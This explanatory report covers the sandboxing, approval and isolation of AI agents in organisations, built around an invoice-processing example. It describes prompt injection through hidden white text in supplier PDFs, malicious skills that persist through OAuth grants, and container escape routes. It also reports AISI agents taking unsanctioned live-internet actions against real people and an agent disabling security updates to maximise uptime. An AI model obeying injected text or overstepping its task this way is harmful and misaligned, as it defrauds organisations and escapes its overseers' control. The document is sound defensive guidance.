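# Sandboxing and managed deployment of AI agents in institutional IT

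## What AI agents can do on an organisation's computers

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use, an agent opens the file, fills in the form or sends the message itself. One common kind, the browser agent, reads, clicks and types on web pages as a person would, so it can operate almost any system that an employee reaches through a browser.

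As with other software, an IT department has to consider who may install an AI agent and what it may access. It also has to consider what the agent might do, because nobody fixes its next action in advance. Departments respond by reviewing the product, isolating it, restricting its accounts and monitoring its activity. In a managed deployment, the IT department has approved and configured the agent and can monitor and stop it. When staff run agents at work without that approval or control, it is called unmanaged use, or shadow AI. How much the difference matters depends on what an agent can access and how it chooses its actions.

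### The agent loop

An AI agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text from the text it receives. The model cannot open a file or click a button itself, so it writes a request, and an ordinary program called the runtime carries it out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

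An AI agent asked to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet works in a loop. The runtime, the software that connects the model to its tools, builds a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the user's request. It passes this list to the model. If the model's output is a request for a tool, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

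A hypothetical finance office collects 300 supplier invoices a week from 25 web portals and enters them in its accounting system. A clerk needs 8 minutes for each invoice, or 40 hours a week. A browser agent needs 6 minutes, or 30 hours of running time a week, and saves staff 40 hours minus any time they spend checking its work.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent for the latest invoice from a stationery supplier. The model first requests to open the supplier's portal. The browser tool loads the page, and the runtime adds the page's text, or a screenshot, to the list. The model then requests a click on the invoices tab and a download of the newest entry. The tool saves a PDF and returns its location. Another request opens the PDF, which adds the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the supplier's bank details to the list. The model requests the entry form in the accounting system, a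 value for each field, and a click on "Save". The system displays a reference number, which is also added to the list, and the model writes a closing message for the clerk. The task takes perhaps a dozen passes through the loop, and the clerk does not have to look at any of them.

By the last pass, the clerk's request and the supplier's PDF are in the same list, and the model processes them together. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. An operating system, by contrast, keeps each program's memory separate and lets programs exchange data only through explicit channels.

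### What the agent inherits from the employee

An operating system checks a user's account to decide whether to open a file. It does not ordinarily distinguish between a clerk and a program she has started. If she installs an agent on her laptop and runs it under her own account, the agent can open her documents and the finance department's shared drive, and can run any program she is allowed to run.

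Signed-in sessions extend an agent's access beyond the laptop. When the clerk logs in to a website, the site leaves a token in her browser and accepts later requests that carry it. An agent that controls the same browser needs neither her password nor the code from her phone. It can read her email if the mailbox is open, and if she can change a supplier's bank details or release a payment, so can the agent. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the relevant credentials listed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) include authenticated sessions, API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants (standing permissions for one service to act in another on a user's behalf) and SSH keys (files that open a connection to a server).

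Security staff use the term *blast radius* for everything an agent could damage or disclose if it failed or if an attacker took it over. Its size depends on the agent's permissions and very little on the task. The invoice job needs 25 portals, a download folder and one entry form. An agent that runs as the clerk has all of that plus her mailbox, the shared drive and her payment rights. If the office gave the same agent its own account for the same job, and that account could only create draft invoices, the worst it could do in a week would be to create 300 bad drafts and disclose whatever the 25 portals display.

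The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued by six government cyber security agencies in May 2026, makes this point with a scenario similar to the invoice job. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. The scenario is hypothetical, but it relies on a long-known mechanism called the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them.

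The organisation already trusts the clerk with all these rights, and people also make mistakes and fall for fraud. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user deceived by a phishing email. But a clerk leaves most of her access unused from one year to the next, works at a speed that colleagues can follow, and would probably wonder why an invoice contained an instruction to forward her mailbox. An agent may differ on each of these points, and the NCSC, as quoted by Turner, says it "does not have common sense or human traits".

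### Error, injected instructions and add-ons

An agent can cause harm through its own errors, without an attacker. A model may misread an amount, enter an invoice twice, or fill a gap with a plausible value. With 300 invoices to enter, an error rate of 1% would mean three wrong entries a week if that were the weekly volume. A model can take in only so much text at a time, so runtimes compress the message list as it grows, and an early instruction such as "never alter a supplier's bank details" may be lost. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to repeat critical instructions. Agents can also pursue a goal too literally. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

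Agents have also overstepped in practice. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident shows that an agent can stray from its assigned task without an outsider steering it, but the rate doesn't indicate how often an invoice agent would do so, because these agents were solving a hacking exercise.

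Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. An attacker can target the finance office without breaking into its network by adding a line to a PDF, in white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the record before saving. The attack is possible because the runtime adds that line to the same message list as the clerk's request. If the model then outputs a request to edit the bank details, the runtime carries it out with whatever rights it has. With 25 portals, the office lets 25 outside parties, and anyone who has compromised one of them, put text in front of the model. The agencies describe a similar attack in which a phishing email leads an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware.

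Many agents also accept add-ons. These are tools, which are programs, and "skills", which are written descriptions of how to reach a goal and may come with their own programs. Pirch and colleagues focus on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users install on their own machines, and on similar systems. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones, and OpenClaw itself had accumulated over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. These figures cover the open end of the market, which Pirch and colleagues chose because it is the most exposed. They note that hosted or managed coding assistants run under tighter control.

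A malicious skill can cause harm without deceiving the model. For example, it can overwrite a helper program so that when the model requests a trusted tool, the runtime starts the attacker's version. Some publishers give a harmful tool nearly the same name as a legitimate one, and the agencies warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Add-ons can also cause harm by accident. A PDF reader that drops a decimal point, for instance, would corrupt the accounts.

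### Why a filter on the model's input cannot be the only defence

The agencies recommend filters that screen a model's input and remove anything that looks like an attack. These filters address prompt injection but do little about other sources of harm. A clean invoice that the model misreads contains nothing hostile to remove, and a skill that replaces a program on the disk does its damage in code that runs outside the model.

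The protection is only partial, even against prompt injection. Ordinary invoices contain instructions, such as to pay a particular account, quote a reference or note a new address. A fraudulent change of bank details may be worded exactly like a genuine one, in which case the text alone can't distinguish them. An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter stopped 99 of every 100 injected texts and its misses were independent of each other, someone who controlled one portal and tried 100 variations would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

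The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. Pirch and colleagues judge that making language models resistant to manipulation looks infeasible for the foreseeable future, and they treat the model as a wholly untrusted component, much as an operating system treats its users. Rules written into the agent's instructions are also vulnerable, because only the model applies them and later text can override them. The NCSC likewise warns against relying solely on a model's built-in safeguards, or on prompting alone. None of these sources argues for dropping filters, but they hold that some limit must still apply when the model makes a wrong request.

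A sandbox is any environment that limits the files, programs, network addresses and accounts a piece of software can reach. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of its host, the computer it runs on. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to memory, files, devices and the network. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and hardware virtualisation separates it from the host. If an agent that processes invoices ran in any of these sandboxes without access to the shared drive, a hidden instruction in a PDF could not make the agent copy it.

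A sandbox cannot stop an agent from entering the wrong amount in a form that the agent has permission to fill in. Pirch and colleagues write that a sandbox protects only if every route to the outside passes through it, so one unrestricted helper program can undo that protection.

### Two official texts

The joint guidance of May 2026 comes from agencies in five countries: Australia's Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and covers those who develop and sell agents as well as those who run them. Under the guidance, organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", start small, and never give an agent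 broad or unrestricted access. They should also ask whether a simpler process, or no process, would do the job. In a blog post on the guidance, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC told organisations that an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

The NCSC published its interim advice as a blog post on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The post followed AISI's report of its July incident, according to *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, a bulletin from the accountants' professional body ICAEW. It is for people who design and operate environments for agents in public bodies and companies of any size, especially those who intend to give agents considerable autonomy. The NCSC advises them to decide first how much autonomy a task needs and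 how much risk they will accept. It also advises them to always run agents in a sandbox, with monitoring and a way to stop them immediately, and to add human oversight for higher-risk uses.

The NCSC described this advice as a stopgap until formal guidance replaces it. That guidance does not appear to have come out by the start of December 2026. In November, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still referred to the August text as interim. On 24 November the NCSC published separate guidance on defending against agents that attackers operate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

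Read strictly, the May guidance rules out the higher-risk uses for which the August advice supplies controls, even though the NCSC contributed to both. Most likely, the May guidance sets the starting point while standards are immature, and the August advice is for organisations that are going further anyway. The invoice job is close to the boundary between low-risk and higher-risk uses. The agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, a draft entry that a clerk can delete is low-risk, but a changed bank account followed by a payment is not. Supplier bank details are arguably sensitive whatever the agent does with them.

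## Reviewing and approving agent software

Before the finance office runs its invoice agent, someone has to decide whether the job counts as low-risk and on what terms it may go ahead. This is software approval, in which the organisation decides which staff, if any, may use a product and under what conditions. Action approval is much narrower, and means a person's consent to one step that an agent proposes while running.

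Most IT departments already have a procedure for vetting software, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. Reviewers of an ordinary program mostly check what data it holds and whether its supplier is sound. For an agent, they also have to review its permissions and assume that it will change after they approve it. A full procedure starts with a request and a check for an approved equivalent, followed by a risk rating, a supplier review, a sandboxed trial, and a decision with conditions and an expiry date.

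### The request and the check for an approved equivalent

Reviewers need to know which edition of a product an office wants to run, because data terms can differ between editions. A supplier may train its models on whatever staff type into the free edition, while the contract for the enterprise edition forbids it. The draft AI Tool Approval Standard of Georgia Tech (2026), a public university in Atlanta, therefore requires requesters to give the exact edition and licence. They must also state who hosts the tool, how staff will reach it, which data it will process and for what purpose, whether anyone will combine data sets in it, and how people will check its output.

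A request for an agent should also list every system it will sign in to and every action it will take there, and name a person who is responsible for it. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for New South Wales government agencies, assigns that responsibility to the business if the agent automates a business process and to IT if it automates infrastructure. It also advises agencies to record the current process time and error rate before a pilot. A finance office may know that a clerk takes 8 minutes per invoice but never have counted the clerk's mistakes, and without that count it can't tell whether the agent makes more.

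Thiago Ferreira, a consultant whom Hurley interviewed for the trade site IT Brew, says that most requests end once employees discover that they already have a tool that does the job or something similar. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* likewise prompts departments to look for an existing agent they could use or copy.

A simpler tool than an agent may also be enough. Digital NSW has a ten-item checklist (unstructured input, unpredictable paths, high volume and so on) and suggests ordinary automation or a chatbot where few items apply. Its examples of ordinary automation include routing invoices by fixed rules. In the finance office's case, scripts written for 25 portals break whenever a portal changes its layout, which favours an agent. But the office needs no agent for any supplier willing to send structured electronic invoices, and a script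 that reads those files contains no model for hidden text to mislead.

Institutions differ on what staff may do while a tool is under review. SUNY Plattsburgh's *Requesting Review of an AI Tool or AI Use Case* forbids them to start the proposed use, buy the service, accept its terms or connect it to university systems. Georgia Tech may grant interim access under several conditions, including that staff use only public or otherwise permitted data and opt out of model training. Such access suits a writing assistant, but an invoice agent can do almost nothing useful with public data.

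### Rating the risk

The rating depends partly on the sensitivity, impact and reversibility of the proposed use. Sensitivity concerns the data the agent can read, including data it doesn't need. Impact is the worst harm the agent could plausibly do before someone stopped it. Reversibility depends on whether a person can undo the result and whether anyone would notice in time. For example, a clerk can delete a wrong draft invoice, but only if she spots it before the payment run.

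Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person sees it. The Canadian guide illustrates four levels of autonomy using meeting scheduling. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, a highly autonomous agent books the meeting on a general instruction, logs what it did and notifies the user. At the top level, the agent monitors calendar changes and reschedules within set limits, referring exceptions to a person.

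Rating sensitivity, impact and reversibility separately and taking the worst of the three is safer than averaging four scores. In an average, a low score for sensitivity could cancel a high score for an irreversible payment. The rating should also go up one level if the agent's actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. Under this rule, the invoice agent rates moderate if it can only create drafts, because it reads prices and bank details and a missed error could cause a wrong payment, but nothing takes effect until a clerk posts the draft. If it could edit supplier records, the impact would be high and the edits would take effect at once, which would put it in the top band.

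| Rating | Example | Minimum isolation | Minimum supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reads public web pages and drafts a summary | A container or similar sandbox, without staff credentials or access to the internal network | The owner samples the output and keeps the logs |
| Moderate | Reads internal business data and creates drafts that a person can delete | A virtual machine that does nothing else, with its own narrow accounts and an allowlist of network addresses | A person checks every result before it takes effect; IT receives alerts and can stop the agent |
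| High | Changes records that other staff rely on, or handles sensitive personal data | As for moderate, with a rebuild before each job and credentials that expire after it | A person approves each change in advance; someone monitors live; a senior manager signs the approval |
| Unacceptable | Takes harmful or irreversible actions with no check beforehand | None is enough | The office redesigns the job or leaves it to staff |

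These minimums are illustrative, and institutions set different limits. The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* requires human approval and limits autonomous action for agents that use tools and act on systems. It adds executive review for agents that work across several university systems. Florida State University restricts its supported agent accounts to data of medium risk or lower, whatever the task. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, while 13% reported fully autonomous agents.

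Some institutions rate the product rather than how it is used. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Ensuring Safe and Responsible Use of AI on Campus* relies on risk scores from a Microsoft security service and treats any application below 7 out of 10 as high-risk. Such scores are quick and consistent, but an invoice agent that only drafts gets the same score as one that edits bank details, because both are the same application.

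An organisation that took the six agencies' advice literally and confined agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would use only the first row. Organisations that go further can often lower a rating by removing a permission, which usually costs less than adding a supervisor.

### Questions for the supplier

If the use looks acceptable, the reviewers turn to the company behind the product. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, advises public bodies to write security requirements into the procurement specification, before they have chosen a supplier and lost their leverage. For an agent, the questions should cover at least the following:

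- How long does the supplier keep prompts, screenshots, downloaded files and logs, and does it or any subcontractor train models on them? A browser agent may send a screenshot at every step, and any of them could show bank details.
- In which country, and on whose computers, do the model, the browser and the stored data sit? Which company makes the underlying model?
- Who bears the loss if the agent enters a false record, discloses data or breaks a portal's terms of use? Does the contract cap that liability, or exclude the agent's actions altogether?
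- Can the customer export a log of each tool request with its time and result?
- Can an administrator block add-ons, restrict websites, remove a user and stop every running agent at once?
- How much notice will the supplier give before it changes the model, and can the customer keep the old version while it tests the new one?
- How quickly will the supplier report a security incident?

The outcome of a review depends on how staff access a product as well as on the product itself. Georgia Tech notes that staff can reach the same model through the vendor's public website or through a cloud service under the university's own contract, and that only the contracted service is likely to permit protected data. It also warns staff against accepting public terms themselves, partly because this weakens the university's position when it later negotiates for everyone. A small office may have no bargaining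 power, in which case it will have to accept the standard terms or go without the product.

The data ethics committee at Purdue University has found that most vendors make many claims without supplying evidence, which slows its reviews. If a vendor claims to follow a risk management framework, the committee expects documents showing that it does.

### What certificates and component lists prove

Suppliers often respond with certificates. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found a functioning system for managing information security within a stated scope. A certificate for the supplier's data centre may not cover a recently launched agent. A SOC 2 report, common among American cloud companies, gives an auditor's opinion on the supplier's controls, and the Type II version covers how those controls worked over a period of months. Neither audit tests how the agent behaves, so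 a supplier could hold both documents and still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden as white text on a white background.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components inside a program, usually with their versions. When researchers announce a flaw in one component, the IT department can quickly search its lists for products that contain it. The list does not reveal undiscovered flaws, bad configuration, or malicious code inside a reputable component. It also describes only one release. For a hosted agent, it may cover only the part that runs on the customer's machine and omit the model and most of the runtime, which stay with the supplier.

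NCSC-IE's guidelines count an SBOM, a documented record of patching and independent assurance reports as verifiable evidence, and include a check on whether anyone has reviewed it. Such documents are useful for ruling a supplier out but are much weaker grounds for trusting an agent with the accounts.

### Add-ons as separate software

Anything people can plug into an agent should be approved separately from the agent itself. A skill, a browser extension or a tool server (a program, often on someone else's computer, that offers tools to agents) has its own author and code, and can fail in its own way. Microsoft describes installing a skill as basically installing privileged code, and recommends requiring explicit approval for each installation.

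In practice the organisation blocks all add-ons by default and approves them one at a time. Georgia Tech's *Tool Availability by Security Review Status* lists third-party AI plugins as disabled pending a full risk review. Michigan State University turns off third-party connectors in its ChatGPT workspace and considers exceptions case by case, according to ManageEngine, an IT management vendor. The six agencies recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions, regularly verifying everything on it, and maintaining a registry of third-party components.

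Fixing an add-on to one version matters because an update can make it harmful, after a change of owner or a stolen password. Reviewers approve a specific version, such as 2.3, record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and configure the agent to refuse anything else. This also blocks automatic security fixes, so someone has to read each update and approve or decline it, or the fixed version becomes a hazard.

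Fixing the version also doesn't work for a tool server that an outside company hosts, because the company can change the program without changing its address. The organisation can run its own copy, require notice of changes in the contract, or do without the server. The invoice agent needs at most one add-on, a PDF reader, and an office can avoid this problem by running its own copy.

### Microsoft's review of OpenClaw

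In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers published an assessment of OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent that Pirch and colleagues studied. Their assessment is a useful model because they base their decision on the software's design.

The researchers note that OpenClaw has few built-in security controls and that its loop combines two supply chains, one of untrusted code (skills) and one of untrusted instructions (anything the agent reads). They conclude that the security boundary is now the agent's running environment, which consists of the identities it can use, the tools it can run, and the places where it can store changes that persist between sessions.

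The third part explains why cleanup is hard. In the researchers' example, an attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and a developer installs it, or the agent installs it without asking anyone. The skill reads stored tokens and alters the agent's saved instructions. The attacker then uses the tokens through ordinary interfaces, where the activity looks like legitimate automation. Deleting the skill does not end the attacker's control, which persists through settings such as a new OAuth grant, a scheduled task or a permanently approved tool.

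They conclude that OpenClaw is "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation" and that the right decision for most environments may be not to deploy it. An organisation that must evaluate it should use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, accounts created only for the agent, and non-sensitive data. It should also check the agent's saved instructions for unexpected changes, reinstall regularly, and rebuild at once if anything looks odd.

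Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, since the post matches each recommendation to Microsoft products and contrasts self-hosted agents with centrally managed platforms, which Microsoft sells. The post describes a plausible attack, supported by public reports of malicious skills, but it doesn't report a test or estimate how often such an attack succeeds. The argument doesn't depend on the products, though, and Pirch and colleagues reached a similar view of OpenClaw's design in academic work. At least one university, Colorado State, has gone further and banned OpenClaw from all devices it owns or manages, according to Claw Times, which cites the university's advisory.

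Under the verdict, the finance office cannot install OpenClaw on the clerk's laptop. A virtual machine would meet the isolation requirement, but the restriction to non-sensitive data would probably still exclude invoices with suppliers' bank details.

### The sandboxed trial

A trial shows how the agent behaves on the organisation's own work. NCSC-IE's guidelines call for setting clear readiness criteria before testing begins, since it is easy to be lenient with a product that everyone already wants. An addendum to the Australian government's AI technical standard, published on 4 June (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), bars government agencies from moving an agent past early design or experiment until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security suit its level of autonomy.

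The finance office could load 300 past invoices into a test copy of its accounting system and compare the agent's drafts with the clerk's original entries. Even if the agent made no errors in 300 independent attempts, its true error rate could still be nearly 1% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 invoices without an error and 300 hours of running time. Few offices will wait that long, which is one reason to keep the clerk's check after the trial ends.

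The Canadian guide recommends testing with realistic edge cases and hostile content as well as ordinary inputs. For this job, that means duplicate invoices, foreign currencies, a portal that is down, and PDFs with planted instructions to change the bank details. For each planted instruction, the reviewers should record separately whether the model requested the forbidden change and whether the accounting system refused it. A refusal by the model is encouraging, but the approval relies on the account's permissions.

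### The decision and its conditions at Georgia Tech

Under Georgia Tech's draft standard, for example, staff apply through a central form, often with help from a contact in their own department. The cyber security governance team establishes the technical facts, and the procurement office checks the contract that covers the specific edition requested. Requests for products from vendors that the state of Georgia bans, such as DeepSeek and Baidu, fail automatically.

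The reviewers then set rules for combinations of conditions instead of judging each brand from scratch. The cyber security team presents a combination, such as an enterprise licence, access through the university's cloud contract and a ban on using the data for training, to data stewards, privacy staff and lawyers, who decide which kinds of data are acceptable under it. Later requests that fit an existing rule go through quickly, while a request with a new combination waits until the same people have met.

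Each approval covers one edition of a tool, stated categories of data, and named users and purposes, so permission for a research experiment does not extend to personnel records. Under a July policy, Georgia Tech (2026) lists approved tools on a register, either for the whole institute or for one department. A rejected applicant can resubmit with new safeguards, appeal to the AI governance committee, and finally appeal to the executive sponsors.

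The invoice agent could not use this route because the draft standard covers only tools that people operate. Software that carries out multi-step work with little or no oversight falls under the university's separate automation standards. The division is reasonable, since a rule that pairs an edition with a type of data does not cover the software's actions. It could be awkward to apply, however, because a chat assistant that gains a browser mode may move from one set of standards to the other when somebody changes a setting.

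An agent's approval therefore needs to set conditions on what the agent may do and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Digital NSW adds senior sign-off before production, an entry in the asset register, and a default limit of three to five agents per owner. The security team should also be able to block a decision. At the consulting firm run by Dave Shanker, another of Hurley's interviewees, the chief information officer decides and the security team has a veto.

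### Why an approved agent needs review again

Updates to ordinary software normally come with a version number and a list of changes, but an agent's behaviour can change when the supplier replaces the model behind it, even if nothing looks different to the customer. NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that new weaknesses can emerge after deployment as models change and encounter new data.

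In tests by Microsoft, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts at a set of tasks, compared with 65% for the older GPT-5.4. But it passed 231 of the tasks on all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.4 passed only 128. An office that replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Astra would have an agent that was less capable on average but more dependable, and a trial of GPT-5.4 would not have predicted either change.

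The organisation's own changes matter just as much, such as adding a portal, granting another permission to clear a backlog, or moving the agent to a new kind of document. The Canadian guide calls for reassessment when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions, scope or legal framework change. The University of Minnesota's *Agentic AI Risks and User Responsibilities* requires a review whenever a use case changes significantly or the product changes, particularly for new model versions. The US Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* requires a formal update of a system's authorisation when agent behaviour files or automated steps fall outside its authorised boundary.

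Minnesota's rule could keep a review team permanently busy if a supplier updates its model every month. A shorter check after each update can replace most of that work. The finance office can keep 50 of its trial invoices, including the hostile ones, and have the agent process them again, which takes five hours. A full review then follows only if the results are worse.

All these triggers depend on somebody noticing the change. An expiry date works even if nobody does, because the agent's accounts stop working unless its owner asks for renewal. Six months would be a sensible period for a moderate rating, with a shorter one for a high rating. Andy Boettcher, a chief information officer whom Hurley interviewed, already expects requesters to explain how they will make sure a tool is still successful after six months. An approval should also end when the agent's owner leaves. The Canadian guide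 has departments pause, reassign or deactivate a departing person's agents.

### How long approval takes and how often staff skip it

Published targets for review times are short. Ferreira suggests a couple of business days for low-risk requests and two weeks for full reviews, and Shanker wants staff to get some response within 48 hours. Purdue promises to review low-risk tools within five business days and urgent or familiar cases within two weeks. Medium- and high-risk uses go to a committee that meets on the first Tuesday of each month and needs complete answers a week beforehand. An applicant who finishes the form six days before a meeting will wait 34 or 41 days for the next one.

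Actual times appear to be longer. Unframe, an AI vendor, reports that Vertice, a software purchasing company, put the average procurement cycle in 2026 at 72 days, and at 40 days for new purchases. Those averages cover software in general and include price negotiations, so they are only a rough guide to security reviews of agents. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays* surveyed 200 security and technology leaders at large companies and found that risk and compliance approvals were among the top causes of delay, along with dependencies between teams.

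The number of products to review is also growing. Hurley cites the security company Netskope, which tracked 317 generative AI applications one year and more than 1,600 the next.

Staff often skip approval, though the measurements are rough. KRDO reports that Vanta, which sells software for managing supplier risk, found that 55% of the average organisation's vendors were shadow IT and that only 2% of those ever went through a security review. Together, these figures suggest that a little over half of all vendors have had no review. According to an account of the method published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Vanta drew on thousands of businesses between February 2024 and April 2026 and detected software through their sign-on systems. This method would probably miss tools that employees open with personal accounts. The data also covers software of all kinds among Vanta's own customers, so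 it does not directly measure how often staff skip approval for agents.

Shadow AI Watch reports that only 14.4% of agents in a 2026 study by Gravitee, which sells tools for managing agents, went live with full security and IT approval. It is unclear whether the percentage counts agents or organisations, so it supports little beyond the view that full approval is uncommon.

Managers seem to want both faster approval of AI projects and tighter control over them, and these goals conflict. In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, conducted by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 87% said that AI projects need faster authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. Of that group, 91% also said that their company should approve, monitor and control AI more effectively. Managers reported unapproved tools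 in use at 31% of the companies, and 25% of the companies that had deployed AI quickly reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Fixed rules for familiar cases are the most promising way to meet both goals, since they leave reviewers more time for agents with significant permissions.

### A completed approval record

The invented record below is for the finance office's agent. It limits the agent to drafts, which keeps the rating at moderate.

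| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Finance office: a browser agent to collect 300 supplier invoices a week from 25 portals and enter them in the accounting system |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; the finance systems manager deputises |
| Product | Enterprise edition under the organisation's own contract, with the model version from the trial |
| Approved equivalent | None. The existing scanning software reads PDFs but cannot sign in to portals |
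| Simpler option | Scripts would need repair whenever a portal changed. The office will ask suppliers about electronic invoices before renewal |
| Data | Supplier names, prices and bank details: moderate |
| Impact | A wrong or duplicate payment if the clerk misses an error: moderate |
| Reversibility | The clerk can delete any draft: low risk |
| Autonomy | The agent works through each batch alone, but no entry takes effect until the clerk posts it: no increase |
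| Overall rating | Moderate |
| Supplier's answers | Keeps data for 30 days; does not train on it; hosts it in the same country; exports full logs; lets administrators stop all agents; gives 30 days' notice of model changes; caps liability at one year's fees |
| Evidence seen | SOC 2 Type II report that covers the agent service; SBOM for the desktop component only |
| Add-ons | One PDF reader at a fixed version, on the organisation's own machine. The administrator has blocked all others |
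| Trial | 300 past invoices: 297 correct, two wrong due dates and one duplicate. The clerk's check caught all three. In 20 invoices with planted instructions, the model twice requested a change of bank details and the accounting system refused both times |
| Isolation | A virtual machine that does nothing else; network access only to the portals, the accounting system and the supplier's service |
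| Accounts | Separate portal logins; an accounting login that can only create draft invoices |
| Supervision | The clerk compares every draft with its PDF before posting. IT receives alerts and can stop the agent |
| Forbidden | Editing supplier records, releasing payments, reading email, opening the shared drive |
| Decision | IT director: approval with the conditions above. Security team: no veto. Head of finance: accepts the remaining risk, including the liability cap |
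| Time taken | 19 working days, ten of them waiting for the supplier's answers |
| Expiry | Six months after the decision, when the agent's accounts close unless the owner renews |
| Earlier review | A new model, edition, add-on, permission or type of document; a change of owner; any security incident; more than six wrong drafts in a week |

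## Choosing between a process sandbox, a container, a virtual machine and separate hardware

The approval record for the invoice agent requires a dedicated virtual machine. The IT department could have chosen something lighter, such as a container, or bought a separate computer for the agent. These options differ mainly in how much of the host the agent shares, as can be seen when a program asks to open a file.

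An agent running under a clerk's account needs to read an invoice in the download folder. Programs cannot read the disk directly, so the agent's PDF reader makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. If hidden text in the invoice then leads the model to request the payroll spreadsheet from the finance department's shared drive, without a sandbox the kernel opens that file too, because the agent has the clerk's permissions.

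### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the agent as an ordinary program on the host, but the kernel enforces extra rules on it. macOS includes a sandbox called Seatbelt, and Linux includes Landlock. Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, starts a program with only chosen folders visible to it.

With Seatbelt or Landlock, both requests go to the host's kernel, which checks the account's permissions and then the sandbox's rules. The rules permit access to the download folder but not the shared drive, so the invoice opens and the request for the payroll spreadsheet fails with a "permission denied" error. With bubblewrap, the spreadsheet request fails with an error that no such file exists.

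The agent still shares the host's kernel, and usually the host's installed programs and the clerk's account. A flaw in the kernel could let the agent remove its restrictions. A careless rule is a more likely problem, because an attacker needs no special skill to exploit it. For example, if the rules let the agent read the clerk's whole home folder, it may be able to copy the session tokens that her browser keeps there.

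Process sandboxes start in milliseconds and need almost no extra memory because they don't run a second operating system. Most programs run in them at close to full speed. They also suit work that needs the host's own operating system. For example, Prasakis (2026) points out in *SideKernel* that a Linux virtual machine on a Mac cannot test native Mac applications.

Most sandboxes that come with coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, either work this way or rely on restrictions inside a programming language's runtime. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in AI agent deployments* warns that these sandboxes are often opt-in, so an IT department should not assume the sandbox is on.

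### Containers

A container relies on two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of programs its own view of the disk, the network and the other programs on the machine. Control groups cap how much memory and processor time the group can use.

The PDF reader's request goes straight to the host's kernel, as it would with a process sandbox. The kernel finds the invoice in the container's view of the disk because the administrator has attached the download folder. Nobody has attached the shared drive, so the payroll spreadsheet does not appear in that view.

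Podala Narasimha (2026) explains in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that all containers on a host share its kernel, so a single kernel flaw can be enough for an escape. Administrators can also make an escape possible by attaching too many of the host's folders or by giving the container access to the software that manages containers, which could let the agent start a new container with the whole disk attached. Podala Narasimha's sample settings run the agent without administrator rights, make the container's system files read-only and limit it to one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. These settings make an escape harder, but the agent still shares the host's kernel.

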